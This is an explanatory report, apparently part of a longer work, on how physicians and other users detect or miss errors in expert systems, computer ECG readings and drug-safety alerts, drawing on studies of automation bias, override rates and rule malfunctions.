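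The comparison favours HyperCritic somewhat, because Van der Lei counted the program's own verdicts towards the majority and left out comments that were outside its area or depended on free text, which it could not read. Agreement among the nine judges was low, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As with ONCOCIN's disagreements, a difference of opinion about treatment was weak evidence that anyone had made a mistake.

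One of the main obstacles was that the records contained little of the doctors' reasoning. A medical record, as van der Lei puts it, shows "what I did" rather than "why I did it". If a doctor prescribes a drug that treats both high blood pressure and angina, a reviewer may not be able to tell which condition it was for, and so cannot judge whether it was a good choice. MYCIN's users had asked the program for its reasons, whereas HyperCritic needed the doctor's reasons as input and had no way to obtain them, because its designers had restricted it to what was already in the medical record.

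HyperCritic also did not adjust its comments when a doctor had already considered and rejected the same suggestion. A doctor might accept the general principle behind a comment but have a reason not to follow it for a particular patient. Van der Lei left this problem for future work. HyperCritic was not yet in routine use, and the study tested the quality of its comments, so the study does not show whether doctors who received them treated patients better.

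### A user who can only accept or reject

The psychologist David Woods thought that the usual design of expert systems made it hard for users to catch errors. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes an imaginary but typical computer consultant. The machine selects the questions, the user gathers the answers, and the machine produces a solution, perhaps with an explanation. The user then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers concentrated on building a machine that is usually right, and left the user to collect its data and filter out its bad answers.

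This user has full formal authority to override the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority would matter much in practice. A physician who would face serious consequences for wrongly overriding the machine may follow its advice regardless of the case. Another physician, who resents being responsible for a decision he did not shape, may look for faults in the machine and reject all its advice. Woods called this a double-bind between responsibility and authority. In both cases, the decision no longer depends on whether the advice is good in that instance.

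Filtering is also hard work. Users need some skill at solving the problem to recognise a bad answer, and they keep that skill by practising it. A physician who has let a program choose the drugs for five years may no longer notice when it chooses badly. Woods quotes an account of circuit design software that tried to connect all the wires on a chip and left five undone. The engineer was supposed to finish the job, but he did not know why the program had put anything where it had, so he had to rethink the whole problem.

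Explanations could help with this, but Woods noticed that designers often treated them as a way to get users to accept the machine's solution. He cites a proposal to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. That might make a physician feel heard, but it would also mislead her about what the advice was based on. Some commercial developers were reluctant to show the rules behind each answer because a competitor could collect enough of them to copy the product.

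One remedy is for the user to solve the problem independently and compare answers. Woods objected that the person and the machine then do the same job, when they might achieve more by doing different ones. His objection applies to some extent to ONCOCIN's critiquing, in which the physician and the program each produced a full plan. But comparing two independent plans can reveal a forgotten detail, and Woods allowed that this duplication might suit problems caused by inconsistency or lapses of memory, which were the problems the oncology clinic had.

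He preferred programs that help people while they are still working out what to do. Such a program might warn that a plan lacks something it requires, point out a side effect, or answer a question about what would happen if the user changed one step. Woods named critiquing as one way to build such programs, and HyperCritic, which searched for missing preparations and monitoring, later came close to what he described. The user can weigh such a program's output alongside other evidence instead of accepting or rejecting a finished answer.

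Woods based much of this on studies of control rooms and of people advising one another. Alty and Coombs, for example, studied a computer help service. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it. He often solved a slightly different problem from the one the visitor had. The better meetings were more like conversations, with both people helping to define the problem. These findings are suggestive, but Woods had no experiment comparing the two designs in medicine, and he admitted that very little was known about how well people detect a machine's errors.

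### XCON and the cost of a wrong order

The best-known expert system in daily commercial use during this period came from computer manufacturing, not medicine. Digital Equipment Corporation's customers ordered computers as collections of parts, and each order had to include everything the machine needed to work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based program, R1, to check these orders. It worked out which parts to add or replace and drew diagrams showing how the components fitted together. A typical system had about 90 components. McDermott's paper *R1* (1981) reports that Digital's manufacturing organisation had used the program regularly since January 1980. The company later called the program XCON.

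The program made many mistakes at first, and Digital nearly cancelled it three times. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, trace the doubts partly to the word "expert", which had led people to expect a finished specialist. They describe how the company set up a group to monitor reported problems and sort them into five categories:

- a wrong description of a part in the database
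- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order that someone had typed in
- a misunderstanding by the person who reported the problem

For each of the first four categories, a particular person was responsible for getting the right information and changing the system. A clinician who overrides bad advice usually has no such person to call. The categories also separate faults that look the same from outside. If a finished machine lacks a cable, the cause might be a missing rule or a typing mistake, and a new rule would fix only the missing rule.

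Digital could find errors more easily than a hospital could, because a badly configured computer usually has obvious faults. The parts do not fit, or the machine does not start until another part arrives. Staff could notice such faults without having followed the program's reasoning, and Digital had a strong reason to find the cause because customers paid once their machines were working. In a hospital, a patient who gets worse after the wrong dose might have got worse anyway, and nobody can repeat the treatment to find out.

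Schwartz and colleagues noted that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in limited fields where a program could be useful without being nearly perfect. XCON fits this description. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of the orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers. That figure measures how many orders it could handle, not how many it configured without errors, but Bobrow and colleagues report that configurations were more accurate than before. The technical editors who had done the work could spend their time on the more interesting problems.

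### Thousands of readable rules

The first version of XCON that Digital tested, in 1980, had roughly 750 rules and a database of about 4,000 parts. By the time of the 1986 account, XCON had about 3,500 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) put the total at 6,200 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. The last two counts may not be exactly a year apart, but the number of rules clearly grew very fast.

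Bobrow and colleagues classify about 2,500 of the rules added to XCON. Nearly half improved the program's handling of work it was already supposed to do, with somewhat less than 40% of the total making major refinements to its knowledge and another 10% making minor ones. About 35% covered new types of computer, and 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables.

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the rules also changed each year. With 6,200 rules, that is around 3,100 changes, or 60 a week. If someone had understood every rule in January, much of that knowledge would have been out of date by December. XCON stayed useful because Digital kept paying people to revise it, unlike MYCIN, whose rules had gone out of date because nobody maintained them.

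Every rule was still readable on its own. One of them, roughly translated, applies when the program is putting a certain kind of module into a box, has already chosen which module to try, and some further conditions hold. The program then moves on to checking the panel space for another part. An engineer could understand this rule in a minute, but to decide whether it was correct, she would also need to know which earlier rule had chosen the module, which other rules might apply at the same moment, and what would happen after the check.

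The number of possible interactions between rules grows much faster than the number of rules, because n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. There are 280,875 pairs with 750 rules and 19,216,900 with 6,200, so the number of pairs grew about 68-fold while the number of rules grew about 8-fold. Most pairs have no effect on each other, and the program's division of the job into stages keeps many of them apart. But a person changing a rule has to know which pairs matter, and the text of the rule seldom contains any reference to the others.

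Schwartz and colleagues describe the same trouble in medical programs. Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate how it will interact with every other rule, even though each one looks independent, and new knowledge can interfere with old knowledge in unexpected ways. At Digital, fixing one reported problem could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because they interacted with earlier ones.

This limits how much a trace can help. A trace lists the rules that fired in one case, so a user can inspect them, but it does not show how correcting one of them will affect later orders. ONCOCIN's designers had written programs that checked their rules for gaps and contradictions. Such a program might detect two rules that gave different doses under the same conditions, but it could not determine whether either dose was right for the patient.

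Explicit rules made XCON easier to repair than an ordinary program. Three earlier attempts to automate the work at Digital had failed, at least partly because the engineers had used ordinary programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces interacted and to add new knowledge. But the advantage shrank as the number of rules grew. By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its staff were finding it increasingly difficult to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME.

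## Faulty expert systems and electrocardiogram readers: who caught the errors

Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people detect a machine's errors. By then, the trials of MYCIN and ONCOCIN had measured only how good the advice was. To find out whether users notice bad advice, researchers have to knowingly give them some.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied how 71 people responded to incorrect advice from an expert system. Thirty-six agreed with it every time. The other 35 disagreed at least once but may still have accepted much of it. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, scored lower on questions about what they had read, and rated the cases as easier than the others did.

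Dijkstra explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology in which people sometimes weigh the arguments and sometimes rely on a cue such as the source's reputation. Dijkstra concluded that those who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. The recall scores support this better than the reports of effort do, since someone who had worked through an argument and found it convincing ought to remember it. But the participants' own answers determined which group they were in, so someone who found the cases easy for another reason might have both read less and agreed more.

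An earlier experiment suggests why people might not read closely. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, found that 84 participants considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. A rule with three conditions lets a physician inspect each one, but it may also make her think there is little to check. However, the experiment measured what people believed about the advice, not how many errors they caught.

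### Explanations that persuade

Clancey had complained that MYCIN's traces left out the medical reasons for its rules and the strategy behind its questions. Ye and Johnson (1995) compared traces with both of these kinds of explanation in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that could show its steps, justify them or describe its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their minds the most.

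People can accept more advice without getting better at checking it. Suppose an auditor receives 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and accepts 60% of them regardless of whether they are right. If explanations raise that to 80% for right and wrong advice alike, she will follow 72 right pieces instead of 54, but also 8 wrong ones instead of 6, so she will catch 2 of the 10 errors instead of 4. She may well make better decisions overall, because most of the advice is right, but she is no better at telling which advice to reject. To show that explanations improve checking, an experiment would have to find that people accept less of the wrong advice.

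Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Much of medicine fits that description. A persuasive justification can also do the most harm there, because the user has little else to test the advice against. Knowing the reason for a rule can help a physician see when to break it, as in Clancey's tetracycline example, but it can also make her more comfortable with an outdated rule.

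Users also have to look at the explanation. A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justifications mattered most to users' opinion of a system. It compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to call up, and its results indicate that having to press even one key may affect whether someone views an explanation. MYCIN's WHY command required at least one keystroke.

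A larger and more recent experiment, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had 529 people play a decision game with advice from a program that made errors. People who said they were familiar with the task reported more trust in the program but followed its advice less. Explanations influenced only people who reported very low familiarity, yet showing explanations to those who reported higher familiarity led to automation bias. The last two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither does much to support the idea that explanations help people reject bad advice.

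### Knowing when the program is wrong

In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used probability theory to examine how good a user must be at spotting errors for overriding a program to be worthwhile. They concluded that a program's usefulness depends heavily on whether the user can identify the situations in which the program, or the unaided user, is likely to be wrong. Without that ability, considering the advice and accepting it only some of the time is counterproductive.

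Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a physician working alone is right in 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63 cases and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, where the program is right in 27 and the physician in 7.

| How the physician settles the 34 disagreements | Right decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
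| Always follows the program | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 on average |
| Keeps her own answer in 5 of the 7 cases where she is right and 5 of the 27 where she is wrong | 90 |
| Always chooses correctly | 97 |

The physician in the third row is quite good at telling when to override the program. When they disagree, she keeps her answer 71% of the time if she is right and only 19% of the time if she is wrong. She still does no better than someone who always accepts the program's answer, because the program is right in most of her disagreements with it. In the three cases where both are wrong, nothing prompts her to recheck her answer.

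She would have far more to gain from disagreeing with the program if she were as accurate as it was. That accuracy takes skill, and Woods had worried that people would lose their skills if a program did the work. David Murphy tested a version of this worry with 67 accounting students in an advanced course. He randomly assigned them to work through a series of learning exercises with an expert system that gave explanations, an expert system that gave none, or a practice aid that was not automated.

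Both expert-system groups then did worse on a test of semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts). On a decision case that also drew on episodic memory (memory of particular experiences), the students who had practised without an expert system did significantly better than those whose system had given explanations. The groups did not differ significantly on a task that required them to use analogy to apply what they had learned.

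The explanations evidently did not make up for whatever the students lost by letting the program do the work. The difference on the decision case was between students who had the explanations and students who had no expert system, so it does not show that the explanations were harmful. The experiment also did not cover experienced accountants, who would have learned the subject before using the program. The result matters most for trainees, who in a few years may be checking a program's advice with what they learned while using it.

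### How a computer reads a heart trace

Unlike MYCIN, the computer-read electrocardiogram became routine in clinics. An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. Most modern machines print a suggested diagnosis with the trace. Researchers at NewYork-Presbyterian had found that rhythm errors were common in these computer readings. According to the hospital, at least half of American hospitals and cardiologists used GE Healthcare's system.

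Programs that read electrocardiograms have long worked from written criteria. They measure features such as heart rate, the intervals between waves and the height of each wave, then label whatever meets a criterion for an abnormality. According to Emergency Medicine Cases, an educational site for emergency doctors, the programs label each abnormality separately, without comparing the trace with the patient's earlier ones or considering the patient.

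Electrocardiogram readers commonly look for atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting. This raises the risk of a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants such as warfarin, despite the risk of serious bleeding. On the trace, the heartbeat is irregular and the P wave, a small bump that normally comes before each beat, is missing. But other things can also make a heartbeat irregular, including harmless extra beats, and P waves can be too small to see easily.

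Doctors seldom have access to the criteria an ECG program uses. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, knew of no publication that described in detail how programs detect atrial fibrillation on a standard ECG. They thought the programs probably look for irregular beats and missing P waves, as a doctor would. A physician who sees "atrial fibrillation" at the top of the page cannot tell which beats the program counted as irregular or where it looked for a P wave, but she can check the conclusion against the trace if she knows how to read it.

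### Wrong readings in experiments

Lindow and colleagues describe how Tsai and colleagues tested this in 2003 with internal medicine residents, doctors in their first years of specialist training. The residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group saw the computer's readings for the first set only and the other for the second set only, so one group read each ECG with the computer's help and the other read it without. Two cardiologists decided which computer readings were right.

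| Computer's reading | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

A correct computer reading raised the residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 9. If all errors matter equally, the computer helps on balance whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time (9 ÷ (15 + 9)). This low threshold helps explain why hospitals would keep a program that also causes mistakes. The residents did not simply copy the computer, since they still misread 32% of the traces for which the computer had given them the correct reading.

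Lindow and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hillson and colleagues, in which computer readings helped primary care physicians reach the right diagnosis in simulated cases and cut the time they spent on each ECG by 25%. But in the two cases where the computer got the rhythm wrong, only 24% and 10% of the physicians corrected it.

A wrong computer reading can also influence treatment without changing how the doctor reads the trace. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) randomly assigned residents to see the same ECG with or without an erroneous computer reading. The computer reading had no effect on the residents' own interpretation, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart muscle, compared with 10% of those who did not.

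The difference persisted among residents who had independently read the trace as diagnostic of ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. Of these, 54% of those who had seen the computer's reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who had not. The computer's reading may have served as a second opinion that made them confident enough to act. The experiment used only one ECG, so the size of the effect could be peculiar to that case. But it shows a weakness in studies that record only the doctor's reading, because such a study would have found no harm here.

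### False atrial fibrillation in practice

Outside the laboratory, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, collected 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. They reread every ECG and, where the computer was wrong, searched the patient's records to see what happened next. Lindow and colleagues did much the same at 31 Swedish health centres that used a program from the University of Glasgow. They also included atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants.

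| | Bogun and colleagues, hospital | Lindow and colleagues, primary care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a computer diagnosis | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a wrong diagnosis | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Physician failed to correct it | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 (47%) |
| Patients given unnecessary drugs | 39 | At least 12 |

The error rates in the second row are not quite comparable, because Bogun and colleagues included several ECGs from some patients, while the Swedish study used only the first from each. Counted by trace, the hospital computer's error rate was 19%. The Swedish correction rate covers only the 77 patients whose records contained the physician's own interpretation.

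In the hospital study, most physicians who ordered an ECG corrected the false reading. Among the 92 patients whose reading went uncorrected, 90 had unnecessary tests, 39 received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation. The 39 treated patients were 42% of this group but only 10% of everyone with a false reading. The physicians' checks therefore prevented a good deal of harm, and when they failed, often nothing else stopped the treatment.

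In Sweden that check worked only about half the time. Lindow and colleagues attribute the difference from hospital studies partly to the readers, who were primary care physicians. These doctors need very broad knowledge and cannot be expected to have deep skill in ECGs. Several of the false readings were also hard to detect. Extra beats accounted for about half of the errors, and in one example the P waves were small and visible mainly in one of the traces.

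Twelve Swedish patients received anticoagulants because of the mistake. The records show no major bleeds among them, and five got a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment. A cardiologist corrected all nine of the false readings that physicians asked about. Those physicians presumably had doubts, so the result may not apply to readings that nobody questioned. Lindow and colleagues suggest having skilled readers at the anticoagulation service review the ECGs of patients referred there, which would not depend on the first physician doubting the reading.

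Both studies started from traces on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm, so neither could count the patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed. They also did not measure how often physicians rejected a correct diagnosis. The correction rates therefore measure only over-reliance on false alarms.

### A verdict from a watch

*Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (Avidan, Weizman and colleagues, 2026) included missed diagnoses as well as false alarms. In June 2025 the researchers asked 196 primary care physicians in Israel to read 40 traces from an Apple Watch. Half showed atrial fibrillation and half a normal rhythm, and the watch had labelled half of each group wrongly. Each physician read that a 70-year-old man had palpitations and that his watch had indicated one of the two rhythms. The physicians could also answer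 that they would consult a colleague.

The physicians recognised 74.2% of the traces with atrial fibrillation and 75.2% of the normal ones. A wrong label from the watch multiplied the odds of misreading atrial fibrillation by 32.3 and the odds of misreading a normal rhythm by 16.5. Combined with the overall accuracy, the increase for atrial fibrillation implies that physicians missed about 3% of the cases the watch had labelled correctly and about half of those it had labelled normal. These two estimates are rough because the researchers' statistical model also accounted for features of the traces.

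The traces, rather than the labels, may explain some of that gap. Electrical noise that makes a watch mislabel a trace can also make the trace harder for a doctor to read, and no physician in this study saw a trace without its label. Tsai and colleagues avoided this problem by having residents read the same traces with and without the computer's help, and found a much smaller effect. The physicians in the watch study also saw wrong labels half the time, far more often than they would in practice.

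Physicians who frequently saw such ECG traces made fewer mistakes about atrial fibrillation, but those with longer clinical experience or greater confidence did not. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a study of doctors training in cardiology and other specialties, also found that their confidence corresponded poorly to how well they read ECGs. A clinic that asks for a second opinion only when the first doctor feels unsure will therefore miss many of the errors.

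The watch's users saw only a verdict, so they could check it no better if it came from written criteria than if it came from a learned model. Likewise, the rules in the older ECG programs did not protect physicians from over-reliance, because physicians never saw the rules applied to the trace in front of them.

Seeing the program's reasons might have helped in some cases. In one of the Swedish traces, the program misread ripples as the waves of atrial flutter. The ripples were absent from lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms, and this showed that they came from movement of the patient's left leg. If the printout had marked the ripples as the reason for the diagnosis, the physician would have known what to look for in lead I, but she would still have needed to know that lead I does not involve the leg.

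## Drug-safety alerts: rules that are overridden most of the time

The Swedish physicians who checked heart traces saw the program's verdict but none of its criteria. Doctors who order drugs on a computer usually see more, because the alert names the drug, describes the hazard and often suggests an alternative. If readable advice helps people catch errors, it should do so here, where the whole rule may fit in one sentence.

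### A rule about kidneys

Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals and practices around Boston, wrote its own electronic record, with alerts for 36 primary care practices. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, describe its rules for patients with weak kidneys, who may clear a drug from the body too slowly. When a doctor orders a drug, the program estimates the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. It uses the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which for a man is:

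creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine level)

Weight is in kilograms, blood creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and the result is in millilitres per minute. The result is 15% lower for a woman.

If the clearance is below 50, the program checks for a rule about the drug. The rule for hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic for high blood pressure, has a threshold of 30. Suppose a doctor renews this drug for an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and whose last creatinine level was 1.7. His clearance is 3,600 / 122.4, or 29.4, so the alert appears. One link shows the clearance, and another offers furosemide as a substitute. The doctor can switch drugs, or override the alert and choose a reason, such as past tolerance of the drug.

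She can also verify the man's weight, follow the arithmetic and look up his earlier tests. If his creatinine level was 1.6 last month, his clearance was 31.3, and the same order would not have triggered an alert. In that case, his kidney function has hardly changed, so she might reasonably keep the drug and repeat the test.

The Partners record also had about 5,000 drug-interaction rules, which compared each new drug with the patient's active medication list. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes three levels of these rules. If a pair of drugs was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of them before continuing. If the pair was likely to cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or override the alert by giving a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". For less serious interactions, the program showed a notice that did not interrupt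 her.

### How often overrides are justified

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers who then read the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The ranges for single types of alert are just as wide, and some go lower:

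| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97. But each study used its own criteria, so this agreement shows only that reviewers applied those criteria consistently. Reviewers at different hospitals could still judge the same override differently.

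The spread in the last column shows that an override rate alone is not enough to judge an alert. Doctors may be right to dismiss an allergy alert that they override 90% of the time, but wrong to dismiss a kidney alert with the same rate.

### Two kinds of alert in the same practices

The studies by Slight and by Cho are unusually easy to compare, because both covered the same 36 practices from 2009 to 2011.

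| | Interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Overridden | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 |
| Judged appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% |

If the reviewed overrides were typical, 100 interaction alerts would lead to about 19 unjustified overrides, and 100 kidney alerts to about 55. They were probably not quite typical, because Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and Cho and colleagues included only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts.

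The two groups of reviewers also had different standards, which could explain some of the gap. The review includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient alerts from the same three years. Its override rate for kidney alerts was almost identical, at 78.0%, but its reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

Even so, the low score on kidney alerts has a plausible medical explanation. Prescribers usually justified an override by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which Cho and colleagues accepted in only 58 of 180 cases. A patient can take metformin, a diabetes drug, for years without trouble while his kidneys slowly get worse, so past tolerance is weak evidence that the present dose is safe. Most of the justified overrides were for patients like the man in the example, whose clearance was close to the threshold or had dipped below it temporarily.

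Cho and colleagues also compared the 25 prescribers who overrode the most kidney alerts with ten who overrode fewer. The first group overrode 95.0% of their alerts and the second 78.9%. Reviewers found 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second's. Because these shares were similar, a hospital would have learned very little about prescribers' judgement from their override rates.

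The justification for an override can also depend on what the doctor does afterward. In the interaction study, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which is a good reason if the doctor then orders the blood test. Slight and colleagues checked the records for 121 appropriate overrides with this reason and found that the prescriber had done the monitoring after only 43 of them (35.5%). The doctor only had to click on the reason, and apparently nothing reminded her later to do the monitoring. Across all reasons, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the necessary action.

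### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted alerts at two Saudi hospitals from June 2015 to December 2017. The hospitals' rules produced 4.4 million alerts, and prescribers overrode 95.2% of them. Inpatient drug orders averaged more than three alerts each.

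Almost 80% of these alerts warned that the patient was getting the same drug twice. For example, a doctor who wants to give 9 mg of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, and each extra tablet can set off another duplicate alert. About one in 365 alerts warned of a drug allergy. Physicians overrode 91.3% of those too, and reviewers found 14 of a sample of 37 overrides unjustified.

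The recorded reasons suggest that few physicians thought hard about each alert. They selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates what they did. They typed a reason in 13,461 cases, but about two thirds of these entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Anyone trying to correct a faulty rule could therefore have learned almost nothing from the reasons recorded for four million overrides.

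A study in Seoul comes closer to showing how irrelevant alerts affect physicians' responses to relevant ones. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department, where the program displayed a line of text that required no response. They judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the physician had responded well.

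| | Good response | Poor response | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant alerts (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, but ignoring every alert would have worked about as well, because 92.7% of them were irrelevant. Physicians responded badly to more than half of the alerts that did matter. The study cannot prove that fatigue was the cause, since a busy doctor might also miss a rare warning. The researchers chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, so the share of irrelevant alerts was probably lower in the department as a whole. The researchers' agreement with one another was also only fair to moderate.

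Their work also casts doubt on override rates taken from computer logs. The logs recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden because the physician had changed or removed the order, but in at least 155 of them the physician ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. An earlier study of the same hospital's alerts, which relied on the logs, reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% for these 382 alerts. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the hospital had changed its supplier of rules, but other hospitals that rely on logs may well be underestimating their overrides.

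### Facts missing from the rule

Park and colleagues attribute the irrelevant alerts to rules that do not account for the individual patient's condition. Their sample included dose alerts for epinephrine, which doctors give repeatedly during a cardiac arrest. A rule that compares the total dose with an ordinary maximum will fire during a resuscitation. The physician can quickly read this rule and fully agree with it, but it does not check whether the patient's heart has stopped.

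In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the reasons prescribers gave for overriding alerts were facts that the rules leave out: the patient had already taken both drugs together without harm, the medication list was out of date, the treatment would last only a few days, or there was no reasonable alternative. Someone could add some of these facts to the rules because they are in the record, but others are in free-text notes or known only to the doctor. HyperCritic's designers had the same problem, because the records they used seldom contained the doctor's reasons.

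Adding conditions to a rule also creates new ways for it to fail. Most interactions require the drug to reach the bloodstream, so a rule should usually ignore an ointment or an eye drop. Its writer therefore has to list the routes that count, such as by mouth or by injection. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that came from such lists. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed necessary alerts. A common mistake was to include routes by which the drug doesn't reach the bloodstream. A rule with this mistake might treat ibuprofen gel like a tablet.

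### The rule about drug number 40

Some rules fail without any visible sign. In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the Partners record to evaluators. He chose an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but can damage the thyroid gland. Wright opened the records of several test patients who met both conditions, and the alert did not appear.

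In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when someone changed the record's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, so it still checked for code 40.

The failure was hard to notice because it was gradual. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they would not have needed an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as old patients stopped taking amiodarone and new ones started. The researchers estimated that the alert should have fired 33,293 times during the malfunction, but it fired 23,519 times, leaving 9,774 alerts missing. Fewer patients were affected, since the same alert can fire repeatedly for one person. Programmers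 fixed the rule the day after the demonstration.

Reading the rule would not necessarily have revealed this fault. Its medical reasoning and logic were correct, and a reader would have had to look up number 40 in a separate drug dictionary to find the mistake. But the next fault the group found was visible in the rule itself. After the demonstration, they plotted how often each of the record's 201 active alerts had fired over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. Someone had, apparently by accident, added two clauses to the rule that checked the child's sex and smoking status. Neither clause specified a value to match, so both were always false and the rule could not fire.

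That rule checked whether two-year-olds smoked, which anyone who read it would have questioned. It seems that nobody read it for 850 days, or at least nobody acted on the problem. The researchers estimated that 176,708 alerts were missing. They could not find out who had added the clauses or why. The staff's manual log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and an automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like.

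Doctors reported a malfunction much sooner when it produced extra alerts. A software upgrade once caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, including a suggestion that a healthy two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Many users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. Doctors also complained almost immediately when a database fault caused the program to suggest aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were already taking one. Finding the cause of that fault took several weeks.

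Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven reported at least one malfunction at their own sites, and 24 said users' reports had revealed malfunctions. None was totally confident that existing checks would catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but a later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar faults recurring across organisations and record systems.

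Hospitals that rely on users' complaints will therefore learn about false alarms long before they learn about missing alerts. Plotting the number of alerts revealed both problems, and it would work equally well for a program whose reasoning nobody could read. But once the researchers had found an odd pattern, they needed readable rules and access to the source code to explain it and fix the fault.

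### Alerts for unusual prescriptions

A rule can catch only the errors that its writers anticipated. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains an alternative, which is to look for unusual prescriptions. Developers use past records to build a statistical model of what doctors are likely to prescribe for a given kind of patient. The program flags a new prescription if the model gives it a very low probability. Suppose a doctor means to order an antihistamine but picks a diabetes drug with a similar name from the menu. If the dose is normal and the drug doesn't interact with anything else the patient takes, no ordinary rule fires. But few people without diabetes take that drug, so a learned model could flag it.

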